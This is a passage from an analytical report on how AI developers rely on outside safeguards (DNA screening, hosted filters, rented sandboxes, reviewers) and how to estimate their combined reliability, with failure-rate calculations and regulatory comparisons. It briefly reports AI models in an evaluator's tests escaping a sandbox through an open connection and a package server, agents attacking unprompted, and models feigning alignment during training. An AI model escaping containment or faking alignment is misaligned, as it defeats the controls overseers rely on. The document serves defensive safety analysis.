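In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. It applied through the terms of research grants, so it did not cover private buyers without federal money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan that July again called for screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions. It also called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious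 customers. Without such sharing, a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory rules as part of its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. At the end of 2025, no general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom required every supplier to screen every order.

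The assumption that DNA suppliers screen orders is awkward for a safety case because, although many suppliers do, an attacker can choose where to buy and needs only one that doesn't. The share of the market that screens is therefore a poor guide to the chance of stopping a determined person, though it is a better guide to the chance of stopping someone careless or impulsive who orders from the first well-known company they find. A developer that wants to count screening as a safeguard has to say which of these people its argument is about.

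An American framework also does little about orders placed with suppliers abroad, and a model available over the internet has users in many countries. A developer could limit the assumption to countries with strong screening, but would then need another argument for users elsewhere.

### An outage that removed protection

When a hosted content filter fails open, the deployer's service keeps running without the filter. During an outage in shared internet infrastructure, the customer may remove the protection to restore its service.

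Cloudflare blocks attacks on its customers' websites and also delivers their pages to visitors. On 18 November 2025, a fault in one of its protective systems disrupted that delivery. A file used by the bot-detection system grew too large, software that depended on the file crashed, and visitors to many websites got error messages. The same outage made Cloudflare's spam detection less accurate.

During a Cloudflare outage, some customers restored their websites by routing visitors around the service. Brian Krebs (2025), a security journalist, reported in *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* that this exposed those sites to attacks that Cloudflare normally blocks. Aaron Turner, an expert he interviewed, suggested that developers at some companies might have been careless about common weaknesses in their own code because Cloudflare had been stopping the attacks. Turner advised companies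 that had bypassed Cloudflare to examine their logs from the outage.

Bypassing Cloudflare was understandable, because every minute offline costs a shop money and an attack might never come. But someone making that decision at short notice may not have a list of everything Cloudflare does for the company. If the firm with the data-analysis agent also used Cloudflare to screen its customers' prompts, the same change would disconnect that filter, and the agent would keep working normally without it.

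The firm could have decided in advance to make the arrangement fail closed, keeping the agent offline whenever its prompts can't pass through the filter. The firm would lose business during an outage, and given what happened in San Francisco, it should also consider whether an agent that stops halfway through a job could do harm.

### Whether to count society's defences

In discussing the blackout, Waymo and San Francisco agree that driverless cars rely too much on emergency workers to move them. According to SFCTA's summary of the city hearing, officials said that moving the cars was not the city's responsibility and that its crews should concentrate on emergencies. Waymo acknowledged that position. By then it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers around the world to deal with its cars. The training is useful, but it also prepares public employees to do a job the company would otherwise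 have to pay for.

AI developers face a broader version of this dispute when they estimate the risk from a model. One side holds that the estimate must include society's existing defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging open models by the risk they add to what people can already do with other technology, taking existing defences into account. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds less risk if email providers already block most phishing.

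A developer probably cannot entirely avoid relying on safeguards maintained by others. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, sets a limit on the probability of mass deaths. To estimate how many deaths a model's answers could cause, a developer has to assume something about laboratories, suppliers, police and hospitals. A developer that assumed no defences would greatly overstate some dangers. It might then withhold a useful model, or spend money on a threat that others already handle well.

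The opposing argument is that developers take credit for protection they neither control nor pay for. A developer that counts DNA screening as a safeguard can release a more capable model with weaker safeguards of its own. If screening later gets worse, the public bears the extra risk, and the supplier may never learn that anyone relied on its screening. Several developers can also count the same defence at once. For example, firefighters might be able to cope with any one developer's stranded vehicles but not with all of them together.

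The blackout gives that argument some support. People usually judge a public defence by its record, and Waymo's hotline and the city's fire crews would have looked adequate on most days. During the blackout, demand on all of them rose within the same few hours. A widely used AI model could similarly raise demand on a public defence by increasing the number of attempts it has to stop. Screening staff who examine a few suspicious DNA orders a week may do it well, but that record is little evidence of how they would handle hundreds.

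Misjudging how well an outside defence works can also change the result a great deal. If a developer assumes that screening stops 90% of dangerous orders and it really stops 50%, five times as many get through as the developer expected. The developer may not be able to find out the true figure, since suppliers have commercial and security reasons to keep their failures private.

The first side is right that an estimate of harm must include society's defences. A lower estimate is a fair reason to think that an attack is less likely, but a much weaker reason for a developer to drop a safeguard of its own, because the developer can't repair the supplier's safeguard when it fails, as it could its own. A developer could publish the estimate both with and without the outside defence to show readers how much of the claimed safety depends on it.

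A developer that wants to rely more on a third-party safeguard can help to maintain it. For example, researchers at Microsoft, which sells AI services, found and helped repair a gap in DNA screening software. They did work that the software's makers had not done, and they learned how well the screening worked. Microsoft still doesn't control the suppliers, but this knowledge gives it a better basis for relying on them than assuming they do their job.

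## What several layers are worth together

The firm with the data-analysis agent relies on three safeguards that other companies maintain: its host's content filter, its review contractor and its rented sandbox. To claim that break-ins are acceptably rare, it has to estimate how often an attack would get past all three. Multiplying their failure rates gives that estimate only if each rate is right for the system now in use and the failures are independent, meaning that when one safeguard fails, the others are no more likely to fail than usual.

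Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, the reviewers miss 20%, and the sandbox fails to contain 1% of attempts to reach outside systems. A harmful request here is one that asks the agent to break into somebody's computer, and the firm cautiously assumes that the model always tries. If the failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that gets through is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0001

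or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the sandbox company left an outgoing connection open for half the year. The sandbox stopped nothing during that time, so its average failure rate for the year was (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505, and the share that got through rose to about 1 in 200. That average is misleading, because the share was 1 in 100 while the connection was open and 1 in 10,000 while it was shut. The open connection in Irregular's tests also went unnoticed for about half a year.

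If the reviewers see only what the filter flags, they miss every request it lets through, and the total is 1 in 2,000 even with the sandbox sealed. If the sandbox is also unsealed, the total is about 1 in 40.

| Situation | Filter misses | Reviewers miss | Sandbox fails | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sandbox open for half the year | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
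| Reviewers see only flagged requests | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both faults | 0.05 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 in 40 |

With both faults, the firm's original estimate is about 250 times too low, even if all its test results are correct. The reviewers may catch 80% of the attacks they are shown, but the firm mistakenly applies that figure to attacks they never see.

Many real arrangements fall in between. If the contractor scans the agent's logs with its own software, the software may flag some attacks that the filter missed. If it flags 60% of them and the reviewers catch 80% of those flagged, together they catch 48% and miss 52%. With a sealed sandbox, about 1 request in 3,800 then gets through.

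The firm can also state a limit that doesn't assume the failures are independent. The three safeguards can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. If the sandbox's 1% is right, that limit is 1 in 100. If the sandbox was open for half the year, the filter is the most reliable layer and the limit is 1 in 20. Both limits are much weaker claims than 1 in 10,000, but the firm has to defend only one failure rate for each.

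### A fault that nobody notices

The firm can calculate the figure of 0.505 only in hindsight. Beforehand, it has to estimate the probability that the sandbox is open without anyone knowing, which depends on how often the sandbox gets opened by mistake and how often somebody checks it.

Suppose it opens at a constant rate of λ times a year and then stays open until the next test, when the sandbox company closes it at once. At a time t after a clean test, the probability that it is open is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, average this probability over the whole interval T between tests. For a single safeguard, the result is

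average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, because the chance of a failure during the interval is about λT and a failure starts on average halfway through, leaving half the interval unprotected.

If the sandbox opens by mistake once every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. With weekly tests, it is open about 0.5% of the time. With yearly tests, it is open 21% of the time by the exact formula. The approximation gives 25%, which is too high because λT is no longer small.

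Testing does not reduce the 1% of attempts that escape a correctly configured sandbox. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare combine a standing weakness Q₀ with an unrevealed failure as Q₀ + (1 − Q₀)λT/2. The 0.505 has the same form, with Q₀ = 0.01 and one half in place of λT/2. The table below uses the exact average instead of λT/2 and assumes that the filter and reviewers work as first described.

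| Time between tests | Average chance that the sandbox is open | Sandbox failure rate, including the 1% | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.005 | 0.015 | 1 in 6,800 |
| Month | 0.021 | 0.030 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Three months | 0.060 | 0.069 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Year | 0.213 | 0.221 | 1 in 450 |

Lundteigen and Rausand also show how to use a failed test to estimate how long a safeguard has been down. If a yearly test finds this sandbox open, it will have been open for six and a half months on average, so the firm should search half a year of logs.

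Most tests will pass, which may tempt the firm to stop paying for them. At this failure rate, the firm should expect about 100 weekly tests to pass before one shows that the connection is open.

The table is optimistic in some ways. A test may find only some kinds of fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, handle this by splitting the failure rate in two. Suppose the weekly test can find 80% of the ways the sandbox might open, and only a thorough yearly inspection finds the other 20%. The average is then

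(0.8 × 0.5 × 1/52)/2 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 1)/2 ≈ 0.004 + 0.05 = 0.054

which is about 11 times worse than a perfect weekly test. Nearly all of it comes from the faults that the weekly test can't find, so testing daily would hardly help.

Slow repairs have a similar effect. If the sandbox company takes a month to close the connection and the firm keeps its agent running during that time, that adds about 0.5 × 1/12 = 0.04. The firm can avoid this by stopping the agent until the repair is done.

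Many AI services would also fall outside the formula's limits. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts λT/2 to equipment that faces a real demand at most once a year and at most twice as often as engineers test it, whereas an agent with thousands of customers may face attempted misuse every day. The average still predicts the long-run share of attempts that get through, provided the attempts don't reveal the fault. But the break-ins will come in clusters, perhaps none for two years and then several within a week. If attempts reach the sandbox often enough, almost every accidental opening leads to at least one break-in before the next test, and weekly testing mainly limits how many follow.

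The weakest part of the calculation is λ. A plant engineer can look up failure rates for a common valve, but the firm has no such record for its sandbox company. One known failure in two years is consistent with a wide range of rates. The firm should repeat the calculation with λ several times higher and see whether its argument still holds.

### Two filters with a shared weakness

The firm might buy a second content filter that also misses 5% of harmful requests. If the two filters' misses were independent, 0.25% of harmful requests, or 1 in 400, would get past both. But the filters are likely to share some weaknesses, because their makers may have trained them on similar examples or built them on the same model.

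The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability Q, both fail with probability of about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, or about 1 in 140. Only a tenth of each filter's failures have a shared cause, but those failures account for about 70% of the cases in which both filters fail. In a similar example from Lundteigen and Rausand, where at least two of three sensors must work and β is also 10%, shared failures contribute 87% of the total.

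A third filter would reduce the figure only from 0.0070 to 0.0051, and adding more filters could never bring it below βQ, which is 0.005. At that point, the firm would do better to look for a different kind of safeguard.

The model is crude because it treats every shared failure as disabling the whole group and ignores cases in which, say, two layers out of three fail, as the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, explains in a handbook for its risk analysts. The agency's own models use a more detailed method, with parameters calculated from records of past failures. It still considers the beta factor useful when such data are scarce, and the firm has none for content filters. The firm's choice of β matters a great deal. With β at 0.5, the two filters together miss 2.6% of requests, so the second filter only halves the misses.

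The beta factor suits layers of the same kind, but for layers of different kinds, adding each shared cause separately is clearer. Suppose the filter and the sandbox run in one data centre, and an outage there makes both fail open for nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. During those hours only the reviewers are left, assuming they see unflagged work, so the outage adds 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002 to the probability that every layer fails. This is twice the original total of 0.0001, yet someone assessing the reliability of the filter or the sandbox alone might have treated the outage as negligible.

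### When the process industry counts a layer

Chemical and fuel companies use an established method, called layer of protection analysis, to estimate how much protection several layers give together. An analyst estimates how often a fault occurs, such as a tank gauge sticking, then multiplies that by each protective layer's probability of failing to stop an accident. The calculation is easy, so most of the rules concern what may count as a layer.

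*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that regulators and industry wrote after the Buncefield explosion, sets three conditions that each layer must meet. The layer must be effective, meaning it can detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time without help from another layer. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the danger. It must also be auditable, so that someone can keep checking that it works as designed. In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer that shares a sensor, valve or operator with another layer gets no separate credit.

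The firm's filter might count as a layer against malicious requests from customers, if it covers hacking and the firm can test it regularly. If it screens only requests, it can't count when the agent starts an attack unprompted during an ordinary task, because the customer's request contains nothing to block. The analysis treats each starting event separately, so the firm needs one calculation for malicious customers and another, with one fewer layer, for an agent that misbehaves by itself.

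The reviewers are the hardest layer to credit with reducing risk. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists cases in which the British regulator refuses credit for a human operator, including when the operator relies on the plant control system's sensor, acts through another layer's equipment, or has other demands on their time. Reviewers likewise depend on another layer if they see only what the filter flags, or if they can halt a job only by sending a command to the sandbox. They also have other demands on their time if a contractor assigns them several customers' queues.

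The guidance on fuel storage urges particular caution about relying on people to check other people's work. A checker may confirm that a valve is closed without noticing that it is the wrong valve, because they relied on a colleague to choose it. If completing a task triggers the check, no check happens when the task is forgotten. The guidance therefore recommends claiming no credit for a check unless there is a good reason to expect the checker to spot an error that the first person missed.

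The sandbox looks like the best layer because it can block an attack without recognising it. How independent it is of the filter depends on facts the firm may not know, such as whether the two share a data centre or an administrator. The firm can audit the sandbox only if it can run tests or see the results of someone else's.

Under the guidance, an alarm and its operator together also can't be credited with a failure rate below 10% unless the alarm meets the industry's standard for safety equipment. The same limit applies to other automatic protection. If the firm applied that limit to its filter and sandbox and kept the reviewers' failure rate at 20%, the combined failure rate would be 1 in 500. With no credit for the reviewers, it would be 1 in 100, before allowing for any open connection.

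A fuel-tank rule doesn't bind an AI company, and it may be too strict for the filter, because the company can send a filter thousands of test requests but nobody can stage thousands of tank overflows. A 5% miss rate could be well supported if the test requests resemble real ones. The sandbox's 1% is harder to defend because the main threat to the sandbox is a configuration change, and a good record before the change is no evidence of how the sandbox will perform afterward.

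Companies often got this wrong even when they knew a regulator would read their work. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel storage operators had submitted after Buncefield. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller appeared in more than one layer. Only one analysis included a test of how the result would change if an input were wrong, and that test varied a single input.

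One company claimed that staff training would cut the risk to a fifth, and that its fire alarm and emergency procedures would halve it again. Chambers and colleagues suggested removing both reductions from the estimate, which makes the estimated risk ten times higher. They also wrote that the company's protection layers seemed to have too many parts in common to be effective. They took the documents at face value and made no site visits, so some layers may have been more independent than they appeared, although a safety case also has to be convincing on paper.

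### How often AI models fail together

Sensors and valves have decades of failure records. There is less evidence about how layers made from AI models fail, though several studies have measured how similar the models' mistakes are.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a firm that buys the two best filters on the market may find that they make many of the same mistakes.

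One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were directly related. A firm that bought a safeguard from each company might reasonably think the two were independent.

These percentages can't serve as values of β because they describe how similar two models' mistakes are when both fail, not how often both fail. A filter also has only one way to miss a harmful request, by letting it through. But the results make it hard to justify assuming independence without testing for it.

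Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. If the review contractor replaces its staff with an AI model from the same company as the firm's agent, the new reviewer may accept some of the agent's mistakes because it would make them too.

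*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much correlated errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A vote is a poor comparison for defence in depth, though, because a single layer can stop an attack that all the others miss. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them failed on 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. That is a real gain, but much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. In that case, 15 models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only 0.003% of questions. Some of the 1.6% may be badly written questions. A service that blocked a request whenever any of 15 models flagged it would also turn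 away many harmless customers.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the methods developers use to make models behave well. This matters to the firm if it wants to count its model's refusals as a layer or add a second model as a monitor. They begin with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always coincide.

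They then judge seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Two of the methods, training on ratings from an AI system and training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements, are vulnerable to the same six conditions. A third, training on human ratings, is vulnerable to five of those six. Two developers that rely on these methods could therefore produce models that stop refusing in the same circumstances.

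Some combinations look better, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, paired with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Only one of the seven conditions, that models generalise from their training in dangerous ways, clearly defeats both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai also describe their analysis as exploratory, and their table records judgements rather than measurements. A condition that could defeat two methods won't necessarily defeat both at once, so the table is more useful for deciding which pairs of safeguards to test together than for estimating a probability.

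The best evidence would come from testing the firm's own layers. If two filters each missed 5% of the same 2,000 harmful test requests, and their misses were independent, about five requests would get past both. If 40 did, the second filter would be stopping only 60 of the 100 requests that get past the first.

### Whether extra layers make people careless

The analysis so far assumes that failure rates stay fixed when the firm adds a layer. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security in three ways. An added guard can create a new way for the whole system to fail, for example by helping the attackers. Guards may each do less because they expect others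 to act, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

All of these have counterparts at the firm. A new monitoring supplier needs access to the agent's logs, and anyone who broke into the supplier could use that access. Reviewers may dismiss a doubtful item because they know the sandbox is there. The firm's managers may let the agent take on riskier jobs because people review its work. The fuel storage guidance warns of the same effect on a smaller scale, where a worker who knows someone will check a task may take less care over it.

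In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan by adding more ways a larger guard force could backfire, including by weakening guards' sense that they are valued members of a team. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence of these effects at certain American plants after the government ordered tighter security. But Bunn concluded that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, and Bunn noted that Sagan acknowledges this.

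Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one that adding guards can create new ways for the whole system to fail. The simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether his reasoning is consistent, not whether real guards behave that way.

If reviewers catch 80% of what the filter misses, the firm is better off with them unless their presence makes people so careless about the filter that its miss rate rises from 5% to 25%. That much carelessness seems unlikely, so Bunn's argument is stronger here. But if the reviewers see only what the filter flags, they catch none of its misses, so even a little carelessness leaves the firm worse off. If the firm relaxes the filter because it has reviewers and the miss rate rises to 10%, twice as many attacks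 get through. Sagan's warning therefore applies most strongly to layers that add less protection than people believe.

### Attackers who choose their requests

A 5% miss rate is an average over some collection of harmful requests, and a determined attacker won't send an average collection.

Suppose that one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise. The filter misses half of the hard ones and none of the others, which gives its usual 5%. The reviewers look at everything, and miss 65% of the hard ones and 15% of the others, which gives their usual 20%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 1% of requests get past both. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.65, or 3.25%, because the requests that fool the filter also tend to fool the reviewers. In general,

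average of (p₁ × p₂) = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the filter and the reviewers miss a particular request. The covariance is positive when both find the same requests difficult. This can happen even if the two safeguards have no supplier, equipment or software in common.

An attacker who has learned which requests are hard will send only those, and 32.5% of them will get past both safeguards. With the sandbox sealed, the overall rate is about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 10,000, even though every average in the firm's safety case is correct.

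Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 32.5% chance of getting past the filter and the reviewers, someone who makes ten attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after the first attempt that either of them catches would keep that chance at about a third, at least until the attacker opens another account. A sandbox that is open half the year has an average failure probability of 0.505, but it fails every time against an attacker who can tell when it is open.

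Average miss rates may be reasonably accurate for careless or impulsive users if the firm's test requests resemble theirs. For determined attackers, the firm needs the miss rates on the hardest requests its testers can find, and it should assume that attackers will find them too. The persistence of the models in Irregular's tests suggests that the agent itself may be a determined attacker.

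## Recording who maintains each safeguard

The data-analysis firm can build a dependency record to find out whether its filter and sandbox share a data centre, and to track similar facts. The record is a table in which each row links one safety claim to one outside safeguard that the claim depends on.

A firm's list of paid suppliers is a poor starting point because it includes irrelevant companies, such as office cleaners, and omits anything free or public. For example, a website that moderated comments with Perspective paid Google nothing, and Waymo relies on traffic lights but has no contract for their upkeep.

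It is better to start from each safety claim and ask what must be true outside the firm for it to hold, then ask the same about each answer. For example, the claim that the agent can't reach outside systems holds only if the sandbox company blocks outgoing connections. That requires the cloud company that rents machines to the sandbox company to apply the firewall rules as written, and nobody with an administrator's password to loosen them. If the agent downloads software through a package server, the server must not offer a way out, as Artifactory did for OpenAI's models. These questions could continue down to the makers of the chips, but the firm can stop when it reaches something it can test for itself or a failure it is willing to accept.

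### A row for the rented sandbox

With invented details, the firm's row for its sandbox might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | The agent cannot reach outside systems |
| Safeguard | Isolated machines with outgoing connections blocked |
| Maintainer | Sandbox company |
| Configuration and version | Firewall rule set 14: block everything except traffic to the model's host |
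| Maintainer's own suppliers | Cloud company (machines and firewall); others withheld |
| Evidence | Copy of the firewall rules; results of the firm's own connection test |
| Date last tested | 30 November 2026 |
| Duty to give notice of changes | 14 days for planned changes; none for emergency changes |
| Behaviour on failure | Unknown: nobody has tried switching the firewall off |
| Person responsible | The firm's infrastructure lead, by name |

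Several of these entries are problems the firm may not have known about. The sandbox company can open a connection in an emergency without telling anyone, and nobody knows whether the sandbox fails open or closed. The firm can now renegotiate the contract, run a test, or claim that the sandbox provides less protection.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, asks people who compile software inventories to state whether missing information is unknown or has been withheld. The two cases call for different responses, because a confidentiality agreement may persuade a supplier to share information it has withheld but won't help if the supplier doesn't have the information.

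A safeguard that supports two claims needs two rows, because each claim may depend on it for something different. For example, the firm also counts on the sandbox company to shut down a job on request, which the company could do promptly even with an outgoing connection open.

### From the table to a graph

Once the rows exist, the firm can draw them as a graph, with a line from each claim to each supplier it needs. Suppose the graph has four claims and five suppliers, the fifth of which stores the logs the reviewers read.

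| Safety claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks most requests for attacks | Model host and cloud company |
| The agent cannot reach outside systems | Sandbox company and cloud company |
| Someone reviews suspicious activity the same day | Review contractor and log company |
| The firm can stop a job within five minutes | Cloud company, and either the model host or the sandbox company |

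Either of two safeguards can support the last claim. The sandbox company can shut down the agent's machine, or the host can cut off the agent's access to the model. Both use the cloud company's control system to do this.

To find the weak points, the firm removes one supplier at a time and checks which claims still hold. One claim fails if the firm removes the host, the sandbox company, the review contractor or the log company. Three fail if it removes the cloud company, because the reviewers would still see an attack but the firm could not stop it.

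The firm then tests the loss of each pair of suppliers. Of the ten pairs, only the host and the sandbox company matter in a new way: losing both would make a claim false that would still hold if only one were lost, because they provide the two ways of stopping a job. Engineers call such a group a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that makes a claim false only if all of them happen. A company with 50 suppliers would have 1,225 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

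The cloud company appears in the graph only because the firm asked its suppliers about their own suppliers. Without the field recording their answers, no supplier would seem able to invalidate more than one claim.

The graph is crude because it treats each supplier as either working or failed, whereas a real outage might stop the filter and leave the firewall running. Losing everything the cloud company provides is a worst case, though a stolen administrator's password might cause it. The firm can use the graph to decide where to look first, but it still needs failure rates to estimate how likely these failures are.

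### Three laboratories and one evaluator

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each relied on Irregular to keep their models off the internet during tests. Each laboratory's own graph would show Irregular as an ordinary supplier that supports one or two claims. Only someone who combined the three graphs would see that a fault at Irregular could invalidate the same claim at all three.

Irregular could have drawn the combined graph because it knew its own customers, but the laboratories would have needed Irregular to tell them who else it worked for. Even after the incidents, its account mentions only "a few of our customers". A laboratory probably can't make an evaluator publish its customer list, but it can ask for a contract that requires the evaluator to warn every customer when one of them finds a fault. Irregular now argues that organisations need clearer ways to coordinate and should agree in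 advance how to share evidence such as model transcripts.

If the three laboratories had used different evaluators, one evaluator's mistake would have affected only one laboratory. The laboratories might not have been any safer, though, because a less experienced evaluator might make more mistakes. A shared evaluator can also fix a fault once for all three. The laboratories therefore have more reason to find out whether they share a supplier than to avoid sharing one.

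### What bills of materials leave out

Many software companies already keep part of a dependency record in the form of a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. When someone reports a security flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products use that component. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats, both of which people and software can read.

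CISA's guidance, updated in July 2026, sets out 17 fields for a list of components. Nine describe the list, such as its author and date. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, hash, and the method used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary extension for AI systems that adds information about models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls and performance. It also covers connections to outside services and lists input and output filters as examples of security controls. The firm could therefore record that its host runs a filter. But the extension has no field for the filter's threshold, what happens when the filter is down, or how many people review what it flags. An author could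 add some of this under a heading such as "administrative measures", but the guidance does not require or recommend it.

These gaps follow from the purpose of the lists, which is to match known flaws to known components. That requires a name, a version and perhaps a hash for each component. Settings can change while the components stay the same, so the sandbox company might not have to change any entries if it opened a connection. CISA allows authors to include security-relevant configuration files but does not require it. If the sandbox company included its firewall rules, their hash would change whenever the rules did, and the firm would at least know to ask why.

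Hosted services fit the format badly. Anyone writing a list without access to a component's file should mark its hash as unknown, so the firm's list would have no hash for the host's filter. CISA also warns that hosted software changes so often that issuing a new list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

The lists also name the wrong company for this purpose. CISA asks for the organisation that created each component, and has dropped an older "supplier name" field that proved ambiguous. If one company writes a firewall and another runs it, the list names the company that wrote it, although the firm's safety case depends at least as much on the company that runs it.

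### Interface agreements in car safety

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, requires a development interface agreement when a carmaker and a supplier share development work. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, assigns the safety tasks, and lists the documents that each company must give the other. Companies often write it as a table with a row for each task and a column for each company.

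Such a table could keep each company from assuming that the other is providing the protection. For example, the table in an agreement between the firm and its host might have a row for screening the agent's tool calls. The row would be empty if neither company had accepted the task.

The standard also covers parts that a supplier designs without a particular car in mind. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks whether the car meets those assumptions. A hosted filter is more like one of these parts, because the host builds it for thousands of customers. If the host had written "we assume that the customer restricts what its agent can do", the firm would have known that it had to restrict the agent itself.

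Developers of the most advanced AI models do not currently give customers a safety case for the model itself, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, uses the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. It concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own safety cases.

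ISO 26262 is voluntary, and much of its force comes from carmakers that refuse to buy from suppliers who don't follow it. A small firm that accepts its host's standard terms online can't put that kind of pressure on the host.

### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

The law can give small customers some of the leverage they lack. The European Union's main rule on AI suppliers, whose current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of certain products. The company responsible for putting such a system on the market, called the provider, must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are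 exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised this rule in July 2026. It explicitly names AI models among the things supplied and makes breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The regulation also postpones the rule to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. The rule covers systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a host replacing a filter would count as a significant change to its customer's system.

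The firm's data-analysis agent is probably not high-risk, but a customer who adapted it to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would then have to supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, presumably including any filter known to fail open. The firm can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, and many companies will probably add this to their terms.

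The rule is hard to apply to long supply chains. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. An agent might also connect to a web service while running, without the service's owner learning that a high-risk system uses it. Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only between companies with a direct contract concerning the system, and that each supplier should collect what it needs from its own suppliers. The paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and a narrower duty would suit large suppliers. Even so, a provider probably couldn't negotiate with every company in the chain.

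However, if the host and the sandbox company each pass on only a general assurance, the firm will not learn from them that both use the same cloud company. They would also need to name their suppliers.

Schnurr also argues that suppliers should report changes without being asked, because customers can't ask about a change they haven't heard of. Schnurr lists other customers' incidents with the same product among the things suppliers might share. The article itself mentions neither unprompted notice of changes nor other customers' incidents, so a provider that wants them should write them into the agreement.

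### The register that banks must keep

European financial companies already have to keep something close to a dependency record. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to maintain a register of all their contracts for technology services. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) explains that companies must give more detail, including about subcontractors, when a service supports a critical or important function.

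Supervisors can combine the registers, which no single bank could do. According to the EBA's *Implementing Technical Standards to establish the templates for the register of information*, authorities use the registers to decide which technology suppliers are critical enough to need direct oversight. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of these suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A similar register of AI evaluators would have shown an authority that several laboratories relied on Irregular.

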